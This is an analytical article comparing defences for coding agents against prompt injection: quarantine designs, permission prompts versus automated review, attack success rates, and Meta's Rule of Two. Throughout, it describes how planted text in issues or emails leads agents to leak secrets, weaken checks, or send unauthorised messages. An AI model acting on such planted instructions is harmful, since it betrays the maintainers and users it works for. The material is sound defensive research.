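| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering, so the second channel closed the gap it was meant to close. The averages are less informative about current models, because two older ones account for nearly all the successes. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might do better. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL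 lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85.

A coding agent that delegates work to subagents has the same weak point. If the main agent pastes the quarantined description of the crash into a subagent's task, the subagent receives the stranger's words where it expects the user's instructions. Multi-CaMeL covers this arrangement, in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. It doesn't yet cover agents that communicate through shared files or message queues, where there may be no clear handoff to check.

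Anthropic expects a related problem across sessions, because hostile text that gets into an agent's memory or a project's standing instructions is loaded again every time the agent starts. Unless the text was saved with a label identifying its source, the agent can't tell that a stranger wrote it.

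## Whether people notice a dangerous request

The case against permission prompts depends on the claim that someone who answers dozens of harmless requests will eventually approve a harmful one without noticing. Supporters of automated review, sandboxes and quarantine all make some version of this claim. If a maintainer would usually catch the request to send out the settings file, the other controls are mostly backup, but if not, the prompt gives little protection, however clear its wording.

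### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous request in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it, because only the text on the screen had changed.

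The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that testers refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands. If each command had also needed the tester's approval, the testers would have stopped six of those, leaving 110. They would have stopped about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

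The study reports only how often reviewers refused dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. Auto mode rarely blocked harmless commands in Anthropic's earlier tests, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain its 89 percent.

### Fatigue is only part of the explanation

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop fits what security researchers call habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more they see it. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier work that found habituation to security warnings, and studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood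 them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a brain-imaging study in which varying the appearance of warnings reduced habituation.

But testers who had answered few prompts still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed them. Reducing the number of prompts might keep people near their early rate of catching dangerous commands, but that rate is only about one in six.

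The size of the drop is also uncertain. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap. If people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt before the swap, some of the drop reflects differences between the testers.

One possible reason for the low early rate is that people read only part of a request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent of respondents said they skim requests, 31.8 percent check the file a request names, and 25.2 percent focus on the command or title. One interviewee said that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A maintainer who checked only the file name would recognize a settings file from their own project and might miss the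 outside address later in the command.

Of the respondents, 76.6 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test should have prompted that kind of attention, yet most testers approved them. The respondents and testers were different people, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with self-reported vigilance.

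### Would a real maintainer do better?

Anthropic's testers had little reason to protect the environment they worked in, because it wasn't their own. A maintainer with real keys and real users might check requests more closely. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while a real attacker would try to make the request look routine.

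It's also unclear how much the participants knew about software. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the text of its post but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. Someone who can't read shell commands couldn't have judged the prompt however long they looked at it. Each person saw only one swapped prompt, so the study can't show whether a few people catch nearly everything or everyone occasionally catches something.

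Anthropic compared people with its own automated reviewer and used the result to support a decision about its own product. The post gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders can't check whether those commands resembled actions that auto mode's rules already single out. Willison accepts the basic finding, writing that "Confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation, mainly of the prompt-injection results in the same post.

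People did much better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the user's request. Participants refused 59.6 percent of these but allowed 94.1 percent of the actions that the task required.

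Yan's participants had an easier job. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved. They had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would allow. Seven of their 18 prompts were out of place, compared with one in a whole session for Anthropic's testers. Even so, they spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

An approval in Yan's study also wasn't always a failure to notice a problem. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome, while only seven let it post about the trip.

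Reducing the number of prompts didn't obviously help. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven that were out of scope. They refused 53.9 percent of the out-of-scope actions, slightly less than the group asked about every action. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly choosing to be asked each time, and approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is poor evidence that anyone is catching bad requests.

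The 13.6 percent figure probably doesn't apply to working maintainers. But maintainers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode, and even Yan's participants, who saw fewer and clearer prompts, stopped only about three in five out-of-scope actions. For routine prompts, auto mode's lead is large enough that it would remain even if the study were considerably biased. Neither study tested a maintainer who carefully reviews a few high-stakes changes.

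### What an approval rate can show

Before the tester study, the usual evidence that people weren't paying attention was how often they approved requests. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of prompts, up from the 93 percent it reported in May. It acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argued that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

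Attentive and inattentive users can have nearly the same approval rate. If one request in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99 percent of requests, only one percentage point less than a user who approves everything without looking. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, also allowed about 99 percent of requests in the company's illustrative count.

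Harmful requests are probably rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through the company's API were irreversible. This figure is only a rough guide to coding agents, because a model made the estimates and about half the actions had nothing to do with software. But if harmful requests are rare, a high approval rate is unsurprising even among careful users.

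The rise from 93 to 97 percent is equally hard to interpret. Some users had moved to auto mode by August, so the people still answering prompts may have been a different group, and newer models may have made fewer bad requests. Researchers need the approval rate for requests that deserve refusal to measure attention, so they plant such requests. Among Anthropic's testers, that rate was 86.4 percent.

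Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users would be unlikely to reject so many plans without considering the contents, so the same people apparently do examine larger decisions. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and it appears when changing direction is still easy.

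But a safe plan can still take the wrong approach, so people have more reasons to reject one. The 39 percent is therefore evidence that people pay attention to plans, but little evidence of how well they spot danger. In the running example, the maintainer might approve a sensible plan for the repair before the agent had read the stranger's line. Reviewing the plan would then give no protection against that line.

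### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible action in the local workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

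Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The manual sessions did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag as well as on how often harm occurs. Two equally safe modes could each have ten seriously harmful sessions in 10,000. If the systems flagged 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be about 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions or the share it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

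Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects, habits or access to live systems. These differences could bias the comparison in either direction. For example, if auto mode users gave their agents longer and riskier tasks, the comparison would understate the benefit of automated review. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run under allow rules, so users would not have seen a prompt for them. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people notice danger.

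### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, mostly in the United States, who use coding agents in August and September 2026, and published the results in November. Just over half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Of those, 61 percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The figure was 67 percent among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

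Reviewing code and approving actions are different tasks. A reviewer can read finished code at leisure and return to it later, while someone approving a command has to predict its effects in the middle of other work. Some of those effects, such as a leaked secret, never appear in the code. A maintainer who reads every line of the repair would not learn from it that the agent had already sent away a settings file.

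The 61 percent includes even developers who approve only web lookups without much thought, along with those who approve everything that way. For individual kinds of action, the shares ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey didn't ask about allow rules.

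Developers who knew about the risks of agents reported approving actions less carefully. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey can't show what caused either pattern, but both are reasons not to rely on warnings or training to make people read approval prompts.

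Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't make up for it by approving actions more carefully or adding safeguards. The amount of autonomy varied far more between developers than between kinds of work. A company that leaves these choices to individuals may therefore get very uneven supervision of similar work.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants easily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

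In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one person described checking less after repeated success: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The study concerned faulty code, so it doesn't measure how people answer permission prompts. But it is relevant to the case where a stranger gets a security check weakened as part of a working repair, because the tests would pass and the maintainer would have no visible reason to look again.

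### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Some developers may pay less attention to prompts because they supervise in another way. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 percent to around 9 percent. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

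Experienced users' higher interruption rate is good evidence that they are still involved, but weaker evidence that they catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). None of the five most common reasons was to stop something harmful, although a model sorted the reasons and some corrections may have prevented harm.

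The survey by Wu and colleagues found much the same. Developers intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Part of the gap may reflect how seldom agents try to run such commands. But a developer who interrupts only after noticing a problem, which is often soon enough to correct a misguided edit, is often too late to stop a secret from leaking.

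### What developers want before they let go

Agents reduced the workload of 83 percent of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, but many found the agents demanding to supervise. Of ten supervision activities, 63 percent of respondents rated at least five as very or extremely demanding. Understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written received that rating most often, from 59 percent. Half of the respondents had a lighter workload and also rated at least five activities this demanding.

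Half also agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to agree. The link was weak, but it suggests that adding approval requests could make the rest of a developer's review worse.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into four categories. An answer could fall into more than one category.

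| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work that fits the project | 66% |
| A clear view of what the agent does and why | 35% |
| Limits on what it can access and do | 34% |
| Ways to contain or undo its mistakes | 19% |

Overall, 59 percent of the answers included at least one of the last three. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access or change "without having to supervise every action". The developer was asking for a boundary set in advance, which could include approval for a few chosen steps.

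For the approvals that remain, Wu and colleagues suggest previewing which files or resources an action would affect and what it would change. This has some support from the finding that developers who inspected the line-by-line record of code changes were less likely to approve four of the most sensitive kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. But those developers may simply be more careful, and nobody has yet tested whether a preview helps users refuse bad requests or only makes them more confident when they approve.

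## Whether quarantine is needed, and whether coding agents still work with it

If people approve most of the dangerous commands they see, safety depends heavily on whether the agent proposes them. In published tests, some recent models ignore nearly all instructions planted by strangers, so a maintainer who uses one of these models might reasonably doubt that quarantine is worth the trouble. Supporters of quarantine answer that an attacker can keep trying until something works, but they also have to show that an agent can fix a bug without reading the bug report.

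In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security specialist Bruce Schneier on prompt injection: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." About a year later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. The same article noted that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

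### Fixed attacks on current models

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside company working for Anthropic, ran the same attacks against Claude Code and Codex. It used 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had never had access to, and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

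| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, which left the automated reviewer almost nothing to stop. If the 0.09 percent average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero is little evidence of what auto mode adds. GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable, with 137 successful attacks under full access and 42 under Auto-review. Full access also turns off the Codex sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

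The comparison between the two companies is less certain. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the test, so no attacker had adapted to the models tested. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built for the test, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic singles out browser tasks as the ones where attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often, but results on those tasks are weak evidence about an agent that reads a bug report as text. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

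Even a perfect score on 72 scenarios leaves some doubt. Running each scenario ten times shows whether the result is stable, but it adds no new attacks. If 4 percent of attacks like these worked every time, a random sample of 72 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Later in August, Willison described an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode, and agreed with him that an agent at risk of attack belongs in a sandbox with limited network access.

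### Why repeated tries matter

The Trajectory Labs test resembles an attack by a stranger who sends prepared text, whereas a determined attacker would change the text after each failure. In Anthropic's benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.7, the attack success rate rose from about 0.1 percent on a single attempt to 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts.

If each attempt independently had a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. The measured figure is lower, even though the attacker could learn from failures. Rounding may explain the gap, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.06 percent would round to 0.1 percent and give about 6 percent after 100 attempts. Alternatively, the model may resist some attacks however often they are tried and be weak against others.

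An older model shows this second pattern clearly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate within 100 would have been 99 percent. A single-attempt rate therefore understates the risk from a persistent attacker, though multiplying it by the number of attempts would overstate that risk.

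If a public project's agent starts work on every new issue automatically, an attacker can try again by opening another issue. An attacker who doesn't care which project is compromised can also send the same text to many projects. If the attack succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, trying it on 1,000 projects would yield about one success.

Few people seem to be attempting such attacks so far. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, all 43 of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub would probably have failed. That is reassuring for users of the most resistant models, but less so for users of small, cheap models like the one on which 19 percent of those attacks succeeded.

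### Results on newer models

According to TechFeed, Anthropic has since replaced the benchmark, which its models had nearly saturated. It developed the new one with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The new benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios from coding, tool use and computer use. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time with one attempt and 5.5 percent with 15. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.2 and 2.0 percent. This is clear progress, but a stranger who can file issues for months can make far more than 15 attempts.

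Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated, so resistance to planted text doesn't imply general caution.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on average, compared with about 0.05 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The attacks Trajectory Labs used succeeded five times as often against the same model with full access. A published rate therefore describes a model facing particular attacks in a particular kind of work, and may not carry over to others.

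Coding has usually been the easier setting to defend. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8 percent after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. But the zero success rate in coding may not hold against better attacks. Digital Applied (2026) cites a later adaptive coding test, with 200 attempts per scenario, in which the attack success rate was 2.09 percent for the newer Opus 4.8 and 0.41 percent for Fable 5.

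Comparing companies is harder still because they don't publish the same measurements. VentureBeat looked at the safety documents for leading models in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks through connected services, and Google published no injection results.

On this evidence, quarantine is hard to justify for a developer who watches one of the most resistant models work through a few issues a day. The case for it is stronger when an agent runs unattended on a popular project, or when the model is weaker.

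### Whether some attacks will always work

Better training might eventually make quarantine unnecessary, unless some attacks are impossible for any model to recognise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that such attacks exist. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. A hostile text can describe circumstances in which the harmful action would be right, without containing anything that looks like an order.

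Suppose the stranger writes in the issue that the crash comes from a security check that rejects valid files. If that is true, the correct repair is to relax the check. But the stranger may have made it up, and an agent that can't verify the claim has the same evidence either way.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a proof. They divide what the agent observes into verified evidence and unverified claims, and consider two states of the world that produce identical observations. An action is appropriate in the first and harmful in the second. The agent can't tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability, p, in both. The attack then succeeds with probability p, and the agent wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to one, so training can reduce either only by increasing the other.

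Their experiments also show that a low success rate for fixed attacks can be very misleading. They tested an email assistant, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that the user had not authorised to send anything. Emails prepared in advance got it to send a message 0.67 percent of the time. Then a second model, which had access to the assistant's standing instructions, wrote the emails and revised them after each failure, for up to 15 rounds. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of cases, mostly by making it appear that the user had already agreed. The finished emails also worked unchanged on three models from OpenAI and Google, between 63 and 93 percent of the time. The Claude models that Trajectory Labs tested are newer than Sonnet 4.6, so they might do better.

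The best reply is that the proof applies only when two such states exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such states always exist, because this depends on what the agent can check. A coding agent can check quite a lot. For example, it can run the program on a valid file to see whether the security check rejects it. The harness can also identify which account wrote each comment, so it can disregard a stranger's claim that the maintainer has approved something. That would defeat the most common trick in the email experiment without improving the model. When neither the agent nor the harness can check a claim, the agent can ask the maintainer.

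Clear instructions help too. In another of their experiments, a colleague's email, not intended as an attack, contained one request that the assistant could carry out and one that needed its owner's approval. When the owner hadn't mentioned outside messages, GPT-5.4 sent an unauthorised message in 34 percent of 100 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the owner said that such messages needed approval, both rates fell to zero, while the rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65 to 12 percent. Many users won't state their limits so precisely, and limits that are too broad would stop useful work.

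Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that defences aren't futile, and recommend pairing the model's judgement with a system that verifies claims. Their argument is strongest against full autonomy, because an agent that must decide alone, on claims it can't check, will sometimes obey an attacker or refuse an honest user. Quarantine involves the same trade-off, since it rules out in advance any action that depends on untrusted text. For a coding agent, the question is how much legitimate work this also blocks.

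### Why a plan fixed in advance fits bug fixing poorly

CaMeL plans before reading, which suits a task such as sending Bob a document, where the steps are obvious from the request. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) points out that debugging is different, because the agent has to inspect the project, run commands, see them fail and revise its explanation of the fault.

In the running example, the agent might first suspect the code that opens files, then run a test and find that the failure begins earlier, when the program loads its settings. A plan could include a branch for each possible cause, but the model that writes the plan would have to guess those causes before reading the report.

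Hu and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the agent that edits the code receives nothing from the issue. It fixed none of 232 bugs, while an undefended agent with the same model fixed 61.2 percent. This setup is stricter than the dual-LLM pattern, which allows a choice from fixed categories to pass, but the result shows that the agent needs some information from the issue.

Hu and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. It completed 30.9 percent of the tasks, about half the undefended agent's 61.9 percent. They had limited CaMeL to fewer retries, which they say lowered its score from roughly 35 percent. AgentDojo involves no debugging, so a fixed plan would probably work even less well for coding.

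### Numbers and categories instead of text

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built agents around a broader form of the restricted answers that Costa and colleagues proposed for FIDES. Data may cross from the untrusted side only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, or choices from a list that the developer wrote beforehand. None of these can hold a sentence written by an outsider. The developer also keeps any series of values short, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message.

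A bug passes through their coding agent in five steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the issue and explores a copy of the project. It fills in a form with the type of bug, from a list of about fifty, the likely size of the repair, and the relevant regions of code. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role such as "suspected to contain the bug".
2. The software replaces each file number with the file's name, from an index that it made before the run.
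3. A planner that has never read the issue takes the form, explores a clean copy of the project and writes three possible repair plans in ordinary language.
4. A quarantined judge, which has read the issue, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. A privileged agent receives the form and the winning plan, and makes the repair on another clean copy.

The fourth step lets the judge's detailed knowledge of the issue influence the repair, but only by selecting from text that the stranger never touched. The form has no field for the stranger's unrelated request, so the request goes no further.

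Jacob and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in well-known Python projects. To test whether attacks succeeded, they added a request to each issue for an extra file unrelated to the bug. The undefended agent created the file in 98.9 percent of tasks, and the protected agent never did. But the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3 to 45.0 percent, so the protected agent fixed about 42 fewer bugs, a drop of a third.

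The 98.9 percent figure is much higher than the rates in the Trajectory Labs test, but the attacks were very different. Creating an extra file is harmless in itself, and a model has little reason to refuse to do it during a coding task. Trajectory Labs counted only attacks with irreversible consequences. Current models may be good at refusing requests that look dangerous but poor at noticing when a harmless-looking request came from someone with no authority to make it. Unexplained files in a repair are a nuisance for maintainers and occasionally a more serious problem.

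Jacob and colleagues attribute the lost repairs to the missing issue text. A real issue often explains what the user expected, which error appeared and why an obvious fix would be wrong, and very little of that fits into line numbers and categories. They note that 45 percent is close to the 48 percent that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had achieved on the benchmark without the defense, and they expect stronger models to raise the score. The form also took considerable effort to design. They set aside 52 other tasks for developing the agent, and a team doing a different kind of work would need to design its own form.

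The guarantee covers injected instructions but excludes false information. A dishonest report can still send the agent to the wrong lines. In a project of 4,096 files with up to 1,024 lines each, the position and role of one region can carry at most 35 bits, but that is enough to misdirect the agent. The planner would then look for a fault in correct code and might change it.

### Short hints from an agent that reads the issue

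Twin Agent, published in July 2026 by a group including some of the same researchers, lets ordinary language out of quarantine but limits its length. An Explore Agent reads the issue and the project but can't execute anything. A Safe Agent runs commands and edits the code but can't read the issue. Before each of the Safe Agent's steps, the Explore Agent looks at everything the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters.

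The hints can be short because the two agents already have most of the same information. The Explore Agent only has to supply what the Safe Agent is missing for its next step, not summarise the issue. It might name the right folder if the Safe Agent is searching the wrong one, or give no hint if a test fails for the expected reason. Hints are much closer to how a coding agent normally works than a plan or a form, since they can change after every result.

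Hu and colleagues openly state the assumption that security depends on, which is that short injections rarely succeed against strong models. In their experience, attacks on the latest models need long passages that gradually persuade the model, and the 100-character limit on hints leaves little room for that. A separate model also screens each hint for suspicious content, and the Safe Agent is instructed to treat hints as background information.

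They tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite, after editing each issue to include a request to create or delete a file. The table shows the results alongside those for the type-directed design.

| | Tasks | Bugs fixed, undefended | Bugs fixed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-directed separation | 180 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
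| Twin Agent | 232 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Nothing crosses from the issue | 232 | 61.2% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |

Twin Agent fixed about three more bugs than the undefended agent, a difference well within chance, and cost roughly twice as much to run. The two designs used different base agents and different tasks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between losing 23 points and losing none is too large for those differences alone to explain.

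The protected score of 0 percent applies to fixed attacks. Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that used knowledge of the design, and it succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7 percent. The Explore Agent passed on whatever the attacker wanted in every test of that step. Hostile hints got through the screening at least once in 57 tasks, but in 46 of those the Safe Agent still worked on the real bug.

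Hu and colleagues reran the 11 failures five times each, and none of the 55 runs failed again. They attribute the original failures to randomness in the model, which makes failures hard to predict but doesn't remove them. If each run had a 4.7 percent chance of failing, all 55 would pass about 7 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues agree that any successful attack is a security failure, and suggest using a better screening model or a vote among several runs.

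In a smaller test on 20 tasks, allowing longer hints raised both the share of bugs fixed and the risk of a successful attack. A hundred printable characters can carry more than 600 bits, far more than one region on Jacob and colleagues' form, and the Safe Agent may receive a new hint at every step. Unlike the type-directed design, whose guarantee holds for any model, Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee and depends on the Safe Agent's own resistance to attack. Depending on this resistance is reasonable if the latest models are as resistant as Anthropic's figures suggest, but it means Twin Agent can't replace a resistant model.

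Results outside coding suggest that short hints don't suit every task. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent's overall score was slightly above the undefended agent's, but on tasks that use the chat service Slack, the score fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent. A software project gives the Safe Agent plenty of trusted material, but some other tasks may depend more on the untrusted text.

### Trusting the project but not the issue

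Both designs treat the issue as hostile and the project as safe. In Twin Agent, the Safe Agent can read any file and receives the full output of its commands, with no length limit. The tests placed attacks only in the issues, so they don't show what would happen if the hostile text were in the project.

Trusting the project's own files is reasonable when a few known contributors review every change. A stranger can open an issue but can't change the code without someone's approval. Trusting the files also gives up less protection than it seems to, because the agent runs the project's tests, and a person who could slip hostile text into the files could probably slip in hostile code as well. Quarantine isn't meant to stop hostile code, so a sandbox would have to contain it whether or not the files were quarantined.

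Many projects are less tidy and include copies of other people's libraries, sample files from users and documentation from several sources. A reviewer checking this material for faulty code may overlook a sentence addressed to an agent. Anthropic's example of a project description containing hostile instructions is one such case. The agent's own commands can also bring in text, such as a message printed by a package installer. The Safe Agent would read that message in full, even though a stranger may have written it.

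Developers could treat some of these sources as untrusted too. On AgentDojo, Hu and colleagues treated the output of every tool as untrusted, and a version for coding agents might let only the Explore Agent read outside libraries and downloaded text. But the Safe Agent has to read any file it edits, so this helps only with material that the repair doesn't change. If the maintainer asks the agent to review and correct a stranger's pull request, the proposed code is untrusted text, and the agent that makes the corrections has to read it.

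## Whether the controls cover one another's failures

Twin Agent guards against untrusted text in the issue but relies on a sandbox to contain the project's own code, and reviewers still have to catch harmful edits made inside the sandbox. Every control has gaps like these, so vendors combine several and rely on one to catch what another misses. Anthropic wants its defences to overlap for this reason, and describes auto mode, which lets some harmful actions through, as one layer to use inside a sandbox.

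How much a boundary matters depends on which other controls are in use. Anthropic tells users who switch off permission prompts to run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. For unattended work in auto mode, it recommends such a boundary but doesn't require one.

People often use one control as a reason to drop another. For example, Anthropic's example container for Claude Code is meant to let the agent run without approvals. A maintainer who adds the container and drops the approval prompts has probably made a good trade. But apart from the model's own resistance, the container is then the only control that can keep an instruction planted in untrusted text from causing harm.

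### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for which powers an agent may combine. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three and can't continue in a fresh session, the agent shouldn't run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

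The rule works because an attacker can steal data only if hostile text reaches the agent, the agent has access to data worth stealing, and the agent can send that data out. Meta's example is a spam message that tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no real inbox to read, or can send mail only to approved recipients.

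An agent that fixes the public bug starts with all three properties. It reads a stranger's issue, can open the settings file that contains the key, and can edit code and run commands. The maintainer could remove any one of them.

| Property removed | What the maintainer changes | Effect on the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Describes the bug in their own words and withholds the issue | The agent can work, but the maintainer has to understand the bug first |
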